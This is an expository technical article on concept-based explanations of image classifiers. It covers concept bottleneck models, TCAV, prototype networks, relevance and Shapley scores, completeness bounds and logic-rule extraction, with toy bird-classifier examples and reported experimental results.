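# Formal explanations of how concept-based classifiers combine concepts to predict

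## What is a concept-based classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph of a bird to a species, or a knee x-ray to a grade of arthritis. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the class from the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers in the middle layers mean little to a person. A concept-based classifier is a classifier whose predictions people can describe using concepts, which are properties of the input such as "yellow neck patch" or "curved beak". The designer may build the concepts in, or an analyst may look for them after training.

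The older style of explanation works on pixels. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels where a small change would most alter the output. On a photograph of a bird, it might highlight the throat without showing whether the throat's colour, shape or texture mattered. A concept is meant to remove that ambiguity. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function that gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1. "Yellow neck patch" would give 1 for a photograph that plainly shows the patch, 0 for one that doesn't, and something in between for a blurry one. The concept doesn't need a name under this definition. Researchers use the word loosely, and *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) lists symbolic concepts, concepts found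 without labels, prototypes and textual concepts among its meanings.

### Encoder and head

To talk about concepts inside a network, researchers split the network into two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder turns the photograph $x$ into a list of numbers $z$, called the latent representation, and the head turns $z$ into a class. The split can come after any layer, but researchers often put it just before the last one, because in most networks the last layer is linear. For each class, a linear head multiplies each number in $z$ by a weight specific to that class, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is the class's logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction.

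Here is a made-up bird classifier with two classes and a latent representation of three numbers, each of which happens to stand for a concept. (All constants are zero.)

| Concept | Value for this photograph | Weight for "warbler" | Weight for "sparrow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow neck patch | 0.9 | 3 | −1 |
| Striped wing | 0.2 | −1 | 2 |
| Curved beak | 0.1 | −2 | 0 |

The logit for "warbler" is 2.7 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 2.3. The logit for "sparrow" is −0.9 + 0.4 + 0 = −0.5, so the classifier predicts a warbler.

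In an ordinary network, nothing ensures that the numbers in $z$ correspond to concepts in this way. We have to either make them correspond or find the concepts in whatever form the network represents them.

### Predicting the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then computes the class from those predictions alone. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues built such systems to recognise faces, and Lampert and colleagues built them to identify animals, but neural networks that went straight from pixels to class soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea. Its simple method is to resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has exactly one neuron per concept, and to add a penalty during training whenever a neuron's output disagrees with a human annotation of its concept.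 Only the training photographs need concept labels.

Their bird experiment used a public collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, usually known as CUB, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The head was a single linear layer. They trained the model in several ways:

- The independent version fits the head to the true annotations, separately from the encoder. It got the species wrong 24.0% of the time.
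- The sequential version trains the encoder first and then fits the head to the encoder's own concept predictions, mistakes included. Its error was 24.3%.
- The joint version trains both parts at once and trades concept errors against species errors. Its error was 19.9%.

A standard network with no concepts had an error of 17.5%. The bottleneck models therefore had higher error on birds, and the gap was smallest when training could adjust the concepts a little to suit the task. On knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard one.

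In return, a user can intervene by editing the model's score for a concept, which an ordinary network doesn't provide. Suppose an ornithologist notices that the yellow on the neck in the table's photograph is a leaf behind the bird. She changes the score from 0.9 to 0. The logit for "warbler" drops to −0.4 and the logit for "sparrow" rises to 0.4, so the prediction changes from warbler to sparrow. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on test data, accuracy improved substantially.

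The drawback is that somebody has to annotate all those attributes, which much of the later work tries to avoid. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on bottleneck models, including 2 from 2020 and 50 from 2025. In many of the recent papers, a language model proposes the list of concepts, and CLIP scores each photograph against the list. CLIP is a 2021 model trained on images and their captions to give a picture and a sentence that describes it similar latent representations. The head has changed much less, and linear layers are still by far the most common choice.

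Some designs give the head more information than the concept scores. A concept embedding model, introduced in 2022, represents each concept by a vector of numbers. The user sees one score per concept, but the head predicts from the vectors. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the scores are not enough to reconstruct such a model's predictions, which is one form of concept leakage.

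### Finding concepts in a trained network

An analyst can still search for concepts in the latent representation of a network that nobody trained on concepts. The most direct way is to look at single units. In 2017 Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which compares where each channel of a network is active with hand-marked regions where a concept appears. A channel is a grid of activations laid out over the image. One that is active only over yellow necks would be a good candidate for "yellow neck patch".

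Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) define a concept in *OPTIMUS-Prime* as whatever activates a given neuron, but concede that such concepts rarely match features a person would recognise. Networks can spread one property over many neurons and use one neuron for several properties.

This is why much of the field works with directions instead. The representation $z$ can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so that moving any point along the direction gives a representation with more of the concept in it. A vector in that direction is called a concept vector. The best-known method for finding one is TCAV (Kim et al., 2018). To find the vector for a yellow neck patch, an analyst collects photographs with and without one, runs them through the encoder,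 and fits a flat boundary between the two groups of points. The concept vector is perpendicular to the boundary. TCAV then measures how much a class score changes for a small step along the vector, which is one kind of concept relevance score.

TCAV needs labelled photographs for every concept. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) get concept vectors from text instead. For each concept, they write a set of captions that mention it, encode them with CLIP's text encoder and average the results. The classifier's latent space differs from CLIP's, so they also fit a linear map that brings the classifier's representation of each training image as close as possible to CLIP's representation of the same image. The strength of a concept in a photograph is the cosine of the angle between the photograph's representation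 and the concept vector. It is positive when the angle is less than 90 degrees, zero at 90 degrees and negative when the angle is larger.

A result from Koh and colleagues bears on the assumption that each concept lies along one direction. They took a standard bird network, trained without concepts, and tried to predict each of the 112 attributes from a linear combination of its neurons. The predictions were wrong 9.3% of the time, against about 3.4% or less for the bottleneck models, so much of the concept information could be recovered linearly, but clearly less than in a network built to hold it. A fitting procedure returns a vector whether or not the concept lies along one direction. With labelled photographs, an analyst can measure how well the vector separates those that show the concept from those that don't. Vectors made from captions can't be checked this way unless somebody labels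 photographs, and they also depend on the quality of the map to CLIP.

Other methods look for patterns that recur in the latent representations and name them later, instead of starting from a list of concepts. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites $z$ as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then approximately rebuilds $z$ from that list. Each entry in the list is a candidate concept.

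This approach and the bottleneck are no longer clearly distinct. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao et al., 2026) starts from an encoder that it leaves unchanged, uses a sparse autoencoder to produce a large pool of unnamed candidate concepts, selects the few that the task needs, and trains a simple head on those. The result is a concept bottleneck model whose concepts nobody specified in advance.

### Comparing with stored patches

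A prototype network classifies images by their resemblance to prototypes. These prototypes are the network's concepts, and each is a small patch of a training image, stored as a vector in the latent space. The first widely used design was ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 with the slogan "this looks like that". One of its prototypes might be the throat of a warbler in a particular training photograph.

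Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, set out how the prediction works. The encoder produces a grid of vectors, one for each region of the new image. The network computes the distance $d$ between every region's vector and every prototype, and turns each distance into a similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \log\left(\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A perfect match ($d=0$) gives a large value, and the value falls towards zero as the distance grows. For each prototype the network keeps only the highest similarity found anywhere in the image. These maxima form a list with one number per prototype, and a linear head turns the list into logits. The weight from a prototype to its own class is typically about 1, and its weights to other classes are typically negative.

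After the first few steps, this network works the same way as the toy classifier in the table, with "looks like the throat in photograph 517" in place of "yellow neck patch". But the user gets a picture of each prototype and no name for it. Two throats can resemble each other in colour, texture or lighting, and the user has to guess which of these the network's distance reflects.

Later designs keep this scheme but change some of its components. TesNet measures the angle between vectors instead of the distance, ProtoPool replaces the plain maximum with a score that penalises similarity to the background, and MGProto replaces each stored point with a probability distribution. Soria and colleagues cite recent work attributing most of the accuracy of today's best prototype networks to the switch from distance to angle.

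### One prediction or the whole model

An explanation is local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it concerns a class or the whole model. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, associate pixels with local explanations and concepts with global ones, because many inputs share a concept while a pixel belongs to one image. In practice people use concepts for both. In the toy classifier, the weights are global because a yellow neck patch has a weight of 3 towards "warbler" in every photograph. The product 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is local because it depends on how strongly this photograph shows the patch.

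Some explanations fall in between. Canizales and colleagues compute an explanation for each image, then count how often each explanation occurs across a set of images on which the model behaves similarly, such as all the ships it classifies correctly. The scope also affects how many concepts an explanation needs. Stammer and colleagues point out that a model may need a large vocabulary to cover all its classes, while an easy input needs only a few concepts. Their classification head therefore adds concepts one at a time and stops once its confidence is high enough.

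### Detecting concepts and combining them

Asking why the model predicted a warbler raises two questions. The first is which concepts the encoder detects in the photograph, and whether they are really there. The second is how the head uses those concepts to predict a class. When the encoder mistook a leaf for a neck patch, the error was in detection, and the head worked correctly. If all three concept values had been right and the classifier had still predicted the wrong bird, the error would have been in how the head combined them. Knab and colleagues count the ability to distinguish these errors among the main advantages of bottleneck models.

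A good answer to one question is little evidence about the other. On detection, the bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues got about 97% of the bird attributes right, but their labels describe species, not individual photographs. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, including one whose wings are out of frame. Saralajew and colleagues compared these labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that the two agree in only about 82% of cases. The annotations also contain errors, but a model that detected only what is visible would still score somewhere near 82%. They conclude that a model can score much higher only by recognising the species first and filling in its typical attributes. Such a model may then give "yellow neck patch" a value near 1 for a warbler photographed from behind.

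A concept bottleneck guarantees that the predicted class depends only on the concept layer, but not that a person can follow how. The head for the knee x-rays was a small neural network with three layers. The head for the birds was linear, the most transparent kind, but it still had 200 × 112 = 22,400 weights. Each species' logit is a sum of 112 terms, and the predicted species' logit must be higher than the other 199. A person can read all these numbers and still not know which few concepts determined the prediction.

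## What do concept-relevance scores leave unsaid?

People can't take in thousands of weights at once, so many explanation methods summarize them as concept relevance scores, one number per concept. The scores might show that the yellow neck patch mattered a lot to a prediction and the curved beak hardly at all. Researchers compute these scores in several ways, and a high score means something different in each.

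### Sensitivity, relevance and removal

TCAV's small step along a concept vector $v$ measures sensitivity. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define it for class $k$ and latent representation $z$ as:

$$S_k(z) = \nabla g_k(z)\cdot v$$

Here $g_k$ is the part of the network that turns $z$ into the logit of class $k$, and its gradient $\nabla g_k$ lists how fast the logit rises with each number in $z$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which $S_k$ is positive. If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit on 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. Only the sign of $S_k$ counts, so a steep rise and a barely measurable one have the same effect on the score. Even a random set of photographs yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random counterexamples.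 They discard a concept if its scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

To check TCAV, its developers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the class name written on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where accuracy would drop if a network had relied on the caption. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched the results. In a medical network that graded eye disease, TCAV gave aneurysms a fairly high score for the mild grade, although they are a sign of a more severe one. The network did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones.

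In the toy bird classifier from the previous section, the sensitivity of "warbler" to the yellow neck patch is 3 on every photograph, including those with no patch, because the gradient of a linear head is the same for every input. A TCAV score computed at the layer just before the head can therefore only be 0 or 1.

Concept Relevance Propagation starts from the output and works backwards. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, build it on an older method for scoring pixels. Each neuron $j$ has a relevance $R_j$, which the method divides among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

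$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{c_{ij}}{c_j}\, R_j$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the value of input $i$ times its weight, and $c_j$ is the sum of these products. The relevance of an input is the sum of the shares it gets from all the neurons it feeds, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. To score a concept, Achtibat and colleagues identify it with one channel, set the relevance of the other channels in that layer to zero, and continue back to the pixels. This gives a heatmap of where the concept mattered, and the sum over the heatmap is the concept's score. The toy classifier has only one step to trace, so each concept's relevance is simply its term in the warbler logit, such as 2.7 for the neck patch.

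The researchers also tested whether people could use the results. They added a black border to the pictures and asked participants, 25 for each explanation method, to judge whether a network relied on it. With concept heatmaps and example images, participants recognised the reliance 89% of the time and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time. With the next best method, a pixel heatmap called Grad-CAM, the rates were 75% and 53%.

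Occlusion, the simplest method, removes a concept and measures how the output changes. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026) applies it to a video classifier by setting a concept's score to zero in every segment of the video and recording how far the probability of the correct class falls. In a network without a concept layer, an analyst can use concept erasure, which edits $z$ to remove the concept. Removing the neck patch in the toy classifier lowers the warbler logit by 2.7, which equals the concept's relevance. Occlusion and relevance scores agree here because the head is linear, but they can differ widely in a network with a more complicated head.

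### What the critics say

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, grant that scoring methods are efficient and popular, but object that "they cannot explain how neural networks compose such features to make predictions". They first raise this objection to methods that score pixels, then extend it to methods that score concepts. Both times they support it with citations rather than argument, since their own interest is in a network from which one can extract logical rules.

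Achtibat and colleagues claim to show this kind of composition. Their method can trace relevance from one channel to the channels below it. In one network, a channel for "animal on branch" contributed to recognising a bee-eater, and its relevance came from lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers, among others. This shows what the channel drew on and in what proportions, but not whether it would have responded to the wood without the feathers. If "compose" means the rule by which concepts lead to an outcome, the objection of Barbiero and colleagues stands.

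Canizales and colleagues point out that TCAV doesn't establish whether a concept was necessary for the prediction, meaning that the prediction would change without it, or sufficient, meaning that the prediction would stay the same if everything else were removed. An experiment by Achtibat and colleagues illustrates the same gap for relevance scores. In a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it, they found several channels that responded to the white strokes of the lettering and had high relevance for "safe". They then switched off the 20 most relevant of the channels active on the watermark, one after another, and found that the watermark had helped the network but was "not decisive for correct classification". In another of their examples, the network depended strongly on such an artefact. They had to remove the channels to tell the two kinds of case apart.

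According to Canizales and colleagues, removal has its own weakness because researchers usually erase one concept at a time. In their experiments, the explanation for some ship photographs consisted of two concepts, "bay" and "countryside". Erasing both changed the prediction, but erasing either one alone did not, so a test of single concepts would have found neither necessary. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* acknowledges the same limitation in its own scores, since the effect of masking two concepts together may differ from the sum of the effects of masking each alone.

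Not every score is open to these objections. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) computes the probability that the decision would have changed if certain concepts had taken other values. For a single yes-or-no concept, a version of this probability is an importance score that reflects necessity and sufficiency by design. The framework also allows changes to several concepts together, though it leaves the search for the best set to future work. The objections therefore apply to what the common scores measure and to scoring concepts separately.

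### Two rules with the same scores

A classifier with two concepts, A and B, shows how much can be lost. It outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and its input has both concepts. Under one rule it outputs 1 if A and B are both present, and under another it outputs 1 if at least one of them is.

A widely used way to share credit is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Imagine adding the concepts one at a time, starting from an input with neither. The Shapley value of a concept is the change in output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. Write $v$ for the output with the listed concepts present. There are two orders here, so the value of A is:

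$$\phi(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(A,B) - v(B)\right]$$

Under "A and B", adding A first changes nothing, and adding it second changes the output from 0 to 1. Under "A or B", adding A first changes the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second changes nothing. A's average contribution is one half in both cases, and B's is the same by symmetry.

| | A and B | A or B |
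|---|---|---|
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Output with A only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with B only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of A and B | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Occlusion scores of A and B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The scores are identical, but someone who wants to change the outcome must remove one concept in the first case and both in the second.

*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) helps explain why "A and B" and "A or B" give each concept the same score. It draws on a 1963 theorem by Harsanyi, which breaks any output down into the effects of single concepts and of combinations. The Shapley value divides each combination's effect equally among its members. Under "A and B", the only effect is a joint effect of 1, so each concept gets ½. Under "A or B", each concept has an effect of 1 by itself, and the pair has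 a joint effect of −1 because the second concept adds nothing once the first is present. Each concept therefore gets 1 − ½ = ½.

Occlusion gives different scores for the two rules, but it scores both concepts zero for "A or B", just as it would for a classifier that always outputs 1. Someone who saw only those zeros could conclude that neither concept matters.

One remedy is to score combinations as well as single concepts. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) gives a formula that reproduces a model's output for every choice of which inputs to keep, by adding up the "and" effects and "or" effects of groups of inputs. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ such choices, or 1,024 for ten inputs. The approach is practical only if most of the effects are close to zero, and the paper cites earlier work that found this in most of the networks studied.

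Scores for pairs of concepts can also hide how the concepts combine. Suppose the rule is "at least two of A, B and C". When C is absent, A and B must both be present, so their joint effect is +1. When C is present, either of them is enough, and their joint effect is −1. The Shapley interaction index, a standard score for pairs, is the average of these two effects, which is zero. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) presents the general case: under a majority rule, the index is zero for every pair even though every pair interacts.

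### When the contributions add up

Kůr and colleagues offer the best reply to this criticism. They show that under one common condition the contributions of individual concepts fully account for a class score, and they bound the error when the contributions account for it only approximately.

They consider methods that, like a sparse autoencoder, rewrite $z$ as a list of concept values and use a decoder to turn the list back into an approximation of $z$. Feeding that approximation to the network's own head gives a reconstructed model, whose scores may differ from the original's. The path from concept values to class score must be affine, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of the concept values plus a constant. This holds whenever the decoder and the head are both affine. All the discovery methods in their comparison have affine decoders, so it is enough to split the network just before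 a linear last layer.

On an affine path, a concept contributes its value times its weight. Occlusion gives exactly this number, as do insertion, which adds the concept to an input with no concepts, and gradient-times-input, which multiplies the concept's value by the score's sensitivity to it. The contributions plus a baseline (the score when all concepts are at zero) exactly equal the reconstructed score. Kůr and colleagues call this attribution completeness. The and/or puzzle cannot arise within a class score, because each concept adds the same amount whichever others are present.

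Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) had already proved a related result about rankings in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. For concepts taken from the layer just before the head, occlusion, gradient-times-input and two other rules get the highest theoretical marks on three standard tests of faithfulness. One test checks whether removing the top-ranked concepts first makes the score fall fastest.

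What remains is the difference between the reconstructed model and the original. Kůr and colleagues relate three errors, each of them a root mean square over inputs:

$$\text{MCE} \le \text{FE} \le L_g \cdot \text{RE}$$

- RE, the reconstruction error, is the distance between the original representations and the ones the decoder rebuilds.
- FE, the fidelity error, is the distance between the outputs of the original model and those of the reconstructed model.
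- MCE, the model completeness error, is the smallest error that any head could reach if it had only the concept values to work with.

The constant $L_g$ is the largest factor by which the head can magnify a difference between two representations. The right inequality holds because a reconstruction error is such a difference. The left inequality holds because the decoder followed by the original head is one of the heads that MCE allows, and the best allowed head does at least as well. For a single class with a linear head, $L_g$ is the length of the class's weight vector. The warbler weights 3, −1 and −2 have length $\sqrt{14}$, or about 3.7, so a reconstruction that is off by 0.1 can change the warbler logit by at most about 0.37.

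A further inequality covers the contributions:

$$\text{ATE} \le \text{FE} + \text{ADD}$$

The attribution error (ATE) is the difference between the original score and the sum of the baseline and contributions. The additivity error (ADD) is the difference between the reconstructed score and the same sum. On an affine path, ADD is zero, so the contributions are exactly as accurate as the reconstruction.

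ADD is usually not zero on a curved path. For example, if the score is the product of A and B and both are 1, the actual score is 1, but occlusion gives each concept a contribution of 1, for a total of 2, and insertion gives each 0. If the path is smooth, Kůr and colleagues can still bound ADD by a term that grows with how sharply the path curves and how large the concept values are.

They measured how tight these bounds are on a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They drew 25,000 images for each of three runs, fitted the concepts on half of them and measured errors on the other half. They extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts with five methods, four of which have affine decoders, and split the network either just before its last layer or slightly earlier, where the representation still has a separate vector for each of 49 image locations. Every bound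 held in every configuration, but with very different amounts of slack:

| Bound | Actual error as a share of the bound |
|---|---|
| Fidelity, split just before the last layer | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| Fidelity, split at the earlier point | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| Attribution, affine decoders | 1 |
| Attribution, nonlinear decoder | 0.001 to 0.004 |

The fidelity bound is loose because most of the reconstruction error lies in directions that have little effect on the head, while $L_g$ is set by the direction with the largest effect. At the earlier split, errors at different locations also partly cancel when the network averages over them. To measure completeness, Kůr and colleagues could only test particular heads. The best they found reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%, but they can't rule out a better one.

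With affine decoders, the additivity error was below 0.00002, which is rounding error, but the fidelity error on the same scores was about 6. The contributions therefore added up almost perfectly to a score that was typically about 6 logit points away from the network's. Whether that matters depends on the winning class's lead, but it would be a serious error in any prediction won by two or three points.

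With the nonlinear decoder, the attribution bound was too loose to be of practical use. It exceeded the true error by two to three orders of magnitude, and in one configuration it was about 2,300 when the actual error was about 7. The scoring rule also began to matter. Gradient-times-input had an additivity error of at most 0.25, while the error for occlusion reached about 4.5. Adding concepts improved the reconstruction but did not make the insertion scores noticeably more accurate.

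### From a score to a decision

A prediction depends on which class has the highest score, so even a perfect account of one class's score doesn't fully explain it. Suppose the logit of a class is A + B, where A and B are each 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. On an input with both concepts, each contributes 1, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit of 2. If the only rival class has a constant logit of 1.5, the class wins only when both concepts are present, so the rule is "A and B". If the rival's logit is 0.5, one concept is enough, so the rule is "A or B". The contributions are the same in both cases, so they don't show which rule determines the prediction.

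One response is to explain why a classifier favours one class over a particular rival. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, divide the difference between the two classes' logits among the concepts. They extracted ten concepts from a ResNet-50's representations of beagles and compared beagles with English foxhounds, which the network often confuses. One concept that counted towards "beagle" in the ordinary scores favoured "foxhound" in the comparison. Another was among the most important for beagles in general but did much less to separate the two breeds, since it raised both logits. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the top two concepts in their ranking moved the logit difference in the expected direction more than removing random ones did. They advise against relying on the exact size of the scores, because reconstructing the representations from the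 concepts loses information.

In the toy classifier, the warbler's lead over the sparrow is 2.3 − (−0.5) = 2.8. The neck patch adds 0.9 × (3 + 1) = 3.6 to this lead, while the striped wing subtracts 0.6 and the curved beak subtracts 0.2. Without the patch, the lead would be −0.8, so the patch was necessary. With the patch alone, the lead would be 3.6, so the patch was enough when the other two concepts are absent. A network with 1,000 classes needs the same calculation for each of the 999 rival classes.

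But suppose another photograph shows the same patch on a bird with a fully striped wing and a fully curved beak, so both values are 1. The lead is then 3.6 − 3 − 2 = −1.4, and the classifier predicts a sparrow. Whether the patch is enough depends on how far the other concepts may vary, which the contributions for a single photograph don't show. A claim that a set of concepts is sufficient has to state how far the others may vary and hold throughout that range.

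## Can a trained model's use of concepts be written as a rule?

A logical rule can state what a list of contributions leaves open, namely which combinations of concepts lead to a class. Take the toy bird classifier and treat each concept as simply present or absent. The neck patch adds 4 to the warbler's lead over the sparrow, a striped wing subtracts 3 and a curved beak subtracts 2. The lead is therefore positive whenever the patch is present, unless the wing is striped and the beak is curved as well:

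$$\text{warbler} \leftrightarrow \text{patch} \land \lnot(\text{stripes} \land \text{curved beak})$$

Here ↔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

A person can work out the rule from six weights, but a trained network may pass a hundred concepts through several hidden layers. Researchers therefore usually run the network on data, record what it does and look for a rule that fits the record.

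### From concept values to a formula

The method of Barbiero and colleagues starts during training. Their network reads concept values between 0 and 1, which come either from the data or from an image encoder, and it has a separate first layer for each class. The job of this layer is to make the class depend on few concepts. For each concept $j$ it adds up the absolute values of the weights leading out of that concept, which gives a total $\gamma_j$. It then turns the totals into shares that sum to 1:

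$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/\tau}}$$

The user chooses $\tau$, and a low value gives the concept with the largest total a share of nearly 1. The layer divides every share by the largest one and multiplies each concept's value by the result. This leaves the top concept's value unchanged and reduces the value of any concept with a tiny share to nearly zero.

Training minimises the following loss:

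$$\mathcal{L} = L(f,y) + \lambda \sum_i H(\alpha^i), \qquad H(\alpha^i) = -\sum_j \alpha^i_j \log \alpha^i_j$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. $H$, the entropy of the shares for class $i$, is zero when one concept has the whole share and largest when all concepts have equal shares, so a larger $\lambda$ pushes each class towards fewer concepts. A more common penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, worked less well in a small test with four inputs. One class depended on only two of them, but an irrelevant input had a rescaled share of about 0.99 under the common penalty, compared with close to zero under the entropy penalty.

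After training, the extraction goes as follows:

1. Drop every concept whose rescaled share for the class is below 0.5.
2. Round the values of the remaining concepts, so that 0.5 or more counts as true and anything less as false.
3. Run the network on a dataset and write one row per example, with its true and false concepts and whether the network predicted the class.
4. Turn each row with a "yes" into a formula that joins its concepts with "and", putting "not" before the false ones.
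5. Join these formulas with "or", most frequent first, for as long as accuracy on a validation set keeps improving.

A standard algorithm can then shorten the result. Suppose the toy classifier has seen 150 photographs, with these combinations:

| Yellow neck patch | Striped wing | Curved beak | Photographs | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 60 | warbler |
| yes | no | yes | 15 | warbler |
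| no | yes | no | 70 | sparrow |
| no | no | yes | 5 | sparrow |

The two warbler rows give "patch and no stripes and no curved beak, or patch and no stripes and curved beak", which shortens to "patch and no stripes". This formula agrees with the classifier on all 150 photographs, but it differs from the classifier's rule. The classifier labels a bird with a patch, a striped wing and a straight beak as a warbler, by a lead of 1, but the formula excludes it. This happens because no such bird was in the data, and a formula built from the "yes" rows is false for every combination that never occurred.

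### How well the formulas fit

Barbiero and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: whether intensive-care patients recover, from 90 clinical features; whether a country is an electoral democracy, from 82 political indices; whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, from the ten digit labels; and the species of a bird in CUB, from 108 attributes. Their main measure of a formula's quality, besides accuracy and length, is fidelity. For a formula $\varphi$, a model $f$ and a dataset $D$, it is the share of examples on which the two agree:

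$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\varphi(x) = f(x)\right]$$

| Task | Network's accuracy | Decision tree's accuracy | Fidelity of formulas | Terms in formula | Terms in tree's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 79.1% | 77.5% | 79.1% | 3.5 | 66.6 |
| Democracy | 94.5% | 85.6% | 90.9% | 3.1 | 30.2 |
| Even or odd | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 50 | 47.5 |
| Birds | 93.0% | 81.6% | 99.9% | 3.7 | 45.9 |

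An ordinary neural network scored within about 1.3 points of the network with the entropy layer on every task, so the layer reduces accuracy little, if at all. The ordinary network got 93.1% on birds, against 82.5% for the standard network of Koh and colleagues, so the two sets of bird results aren't comparable. The formulas are short enough to read. For example, the one for the rhinoceros auklet is "medium-sized and buff legs".

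The intensive-care result is much weaker. The formula for recovery is "no liver disease, no stroke and no cancer", and formulas for this task disagree with the network on about one patient in five. Rounding may be part of the reason. In the toy classifier, a photograph with values of 0.5 for the patch and 0.45 for each of the other two concepts has logits of 0.15 for "warbler" and 0.4 for "sparrow", so the classifier favors "sparrow". After rounding, the patch is the only concept present, which matches the clearest warbler row in the table.

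Dropped concepts are another likely cause. The rescaled share of a concept is $e^{(\gamma_j-\gamma_{\max})/\tau}$, so a concept stays in the formula only if its total weight is within $\tau \ln 2$ of the largest. For the birds, where $\tau$ was 0.7, this margin is about 0.49. A concept just outside the margin is left out of the formula, but the network still receives it at almost half strength.

High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. If 200 species are equally common and agreement is measured separately for each species, a formula that is never true agrees with the model on about 99.5% of photographs, which makes a fidelity of 99.9% less impressive. The F1 score ignores correct "no" answers, and the bird formulas' F1 score against the true species was 95.2%.

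The formulas also vary between training runs. Barbiero and colleagues trained on five overlapping portions of each dataset and measured how often the same concepts appeared in the formulas, which was 100% for the digits, 46% for democracy, 36% for birds and 29% for intensive care. A formula therefore describes one trained network, and another network trained on nearly the same data may get a different formula.

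### Logic Explained Networks

*Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021), from much the same team, extends the table-and-formula extraction to any network whose inputs are named concepts and whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. The network can be the classifier itself, or it can learn to copy the outputs of a black-box classifier. If it is a copy, the formula explains the original classifier only to the extent that the copy matches it.

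They also separate the two directions that "exactly when" combines. The rule "if warbler, then patch" makes the patch necessary for a warbler, and "if patch, then warbler" makes it sufficient. Each rule has its own training penalty, the first for a low output on a true warbler and the second for a high output on anything else. Their experiments use the two-way rule.

The measurements of Barbiero and colleagues don't support the claim by Ciravegna and colleagues that, when the network is itself the classifier, "the extracted explanations will perfectly match the classifier predictions". The formulas from their own network had a fidelity of 79%. The team also tested the ψ network, an earlier design on which the framework builds, which prunes each neuron down to a few inputs so that the neuron's behaviour is easy to write as logic. Pruning simplifies the formulas but doesn't remove the rounding,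 and their fidelity was between 52% and 77%.

Concepts can also be found without annotators. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (2023) applies a Logic Explained Network to tissue images, using clusters of a trained network's activations as the concepts. Each explanation lists which clusters are present or absent, but a clinician still has to work out what each cluster shows.

### Rules about where the concepts are

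A formula based only on which concepts are present or absent can describe a teapot as "handle and spout", but it can't express where the spout is. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, add this spatial information with CoReX, which combines Concept Relevance Propagation, described in the previous section, with inductive logic programming. The latter, a technique from 1991, learns logical rules from examples and known facts.

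For each image, CoReX keeps the channels of the last convolutional layer whose relevance for the class exceeds a threshold. It locates each channel in the image, draws a polygon around it and computes how the polygons relate, for example whether one overlaps another or lies to its right. These relations are the facts, and the images are the examples, each labelled with the network's prediction even when it is wrong.

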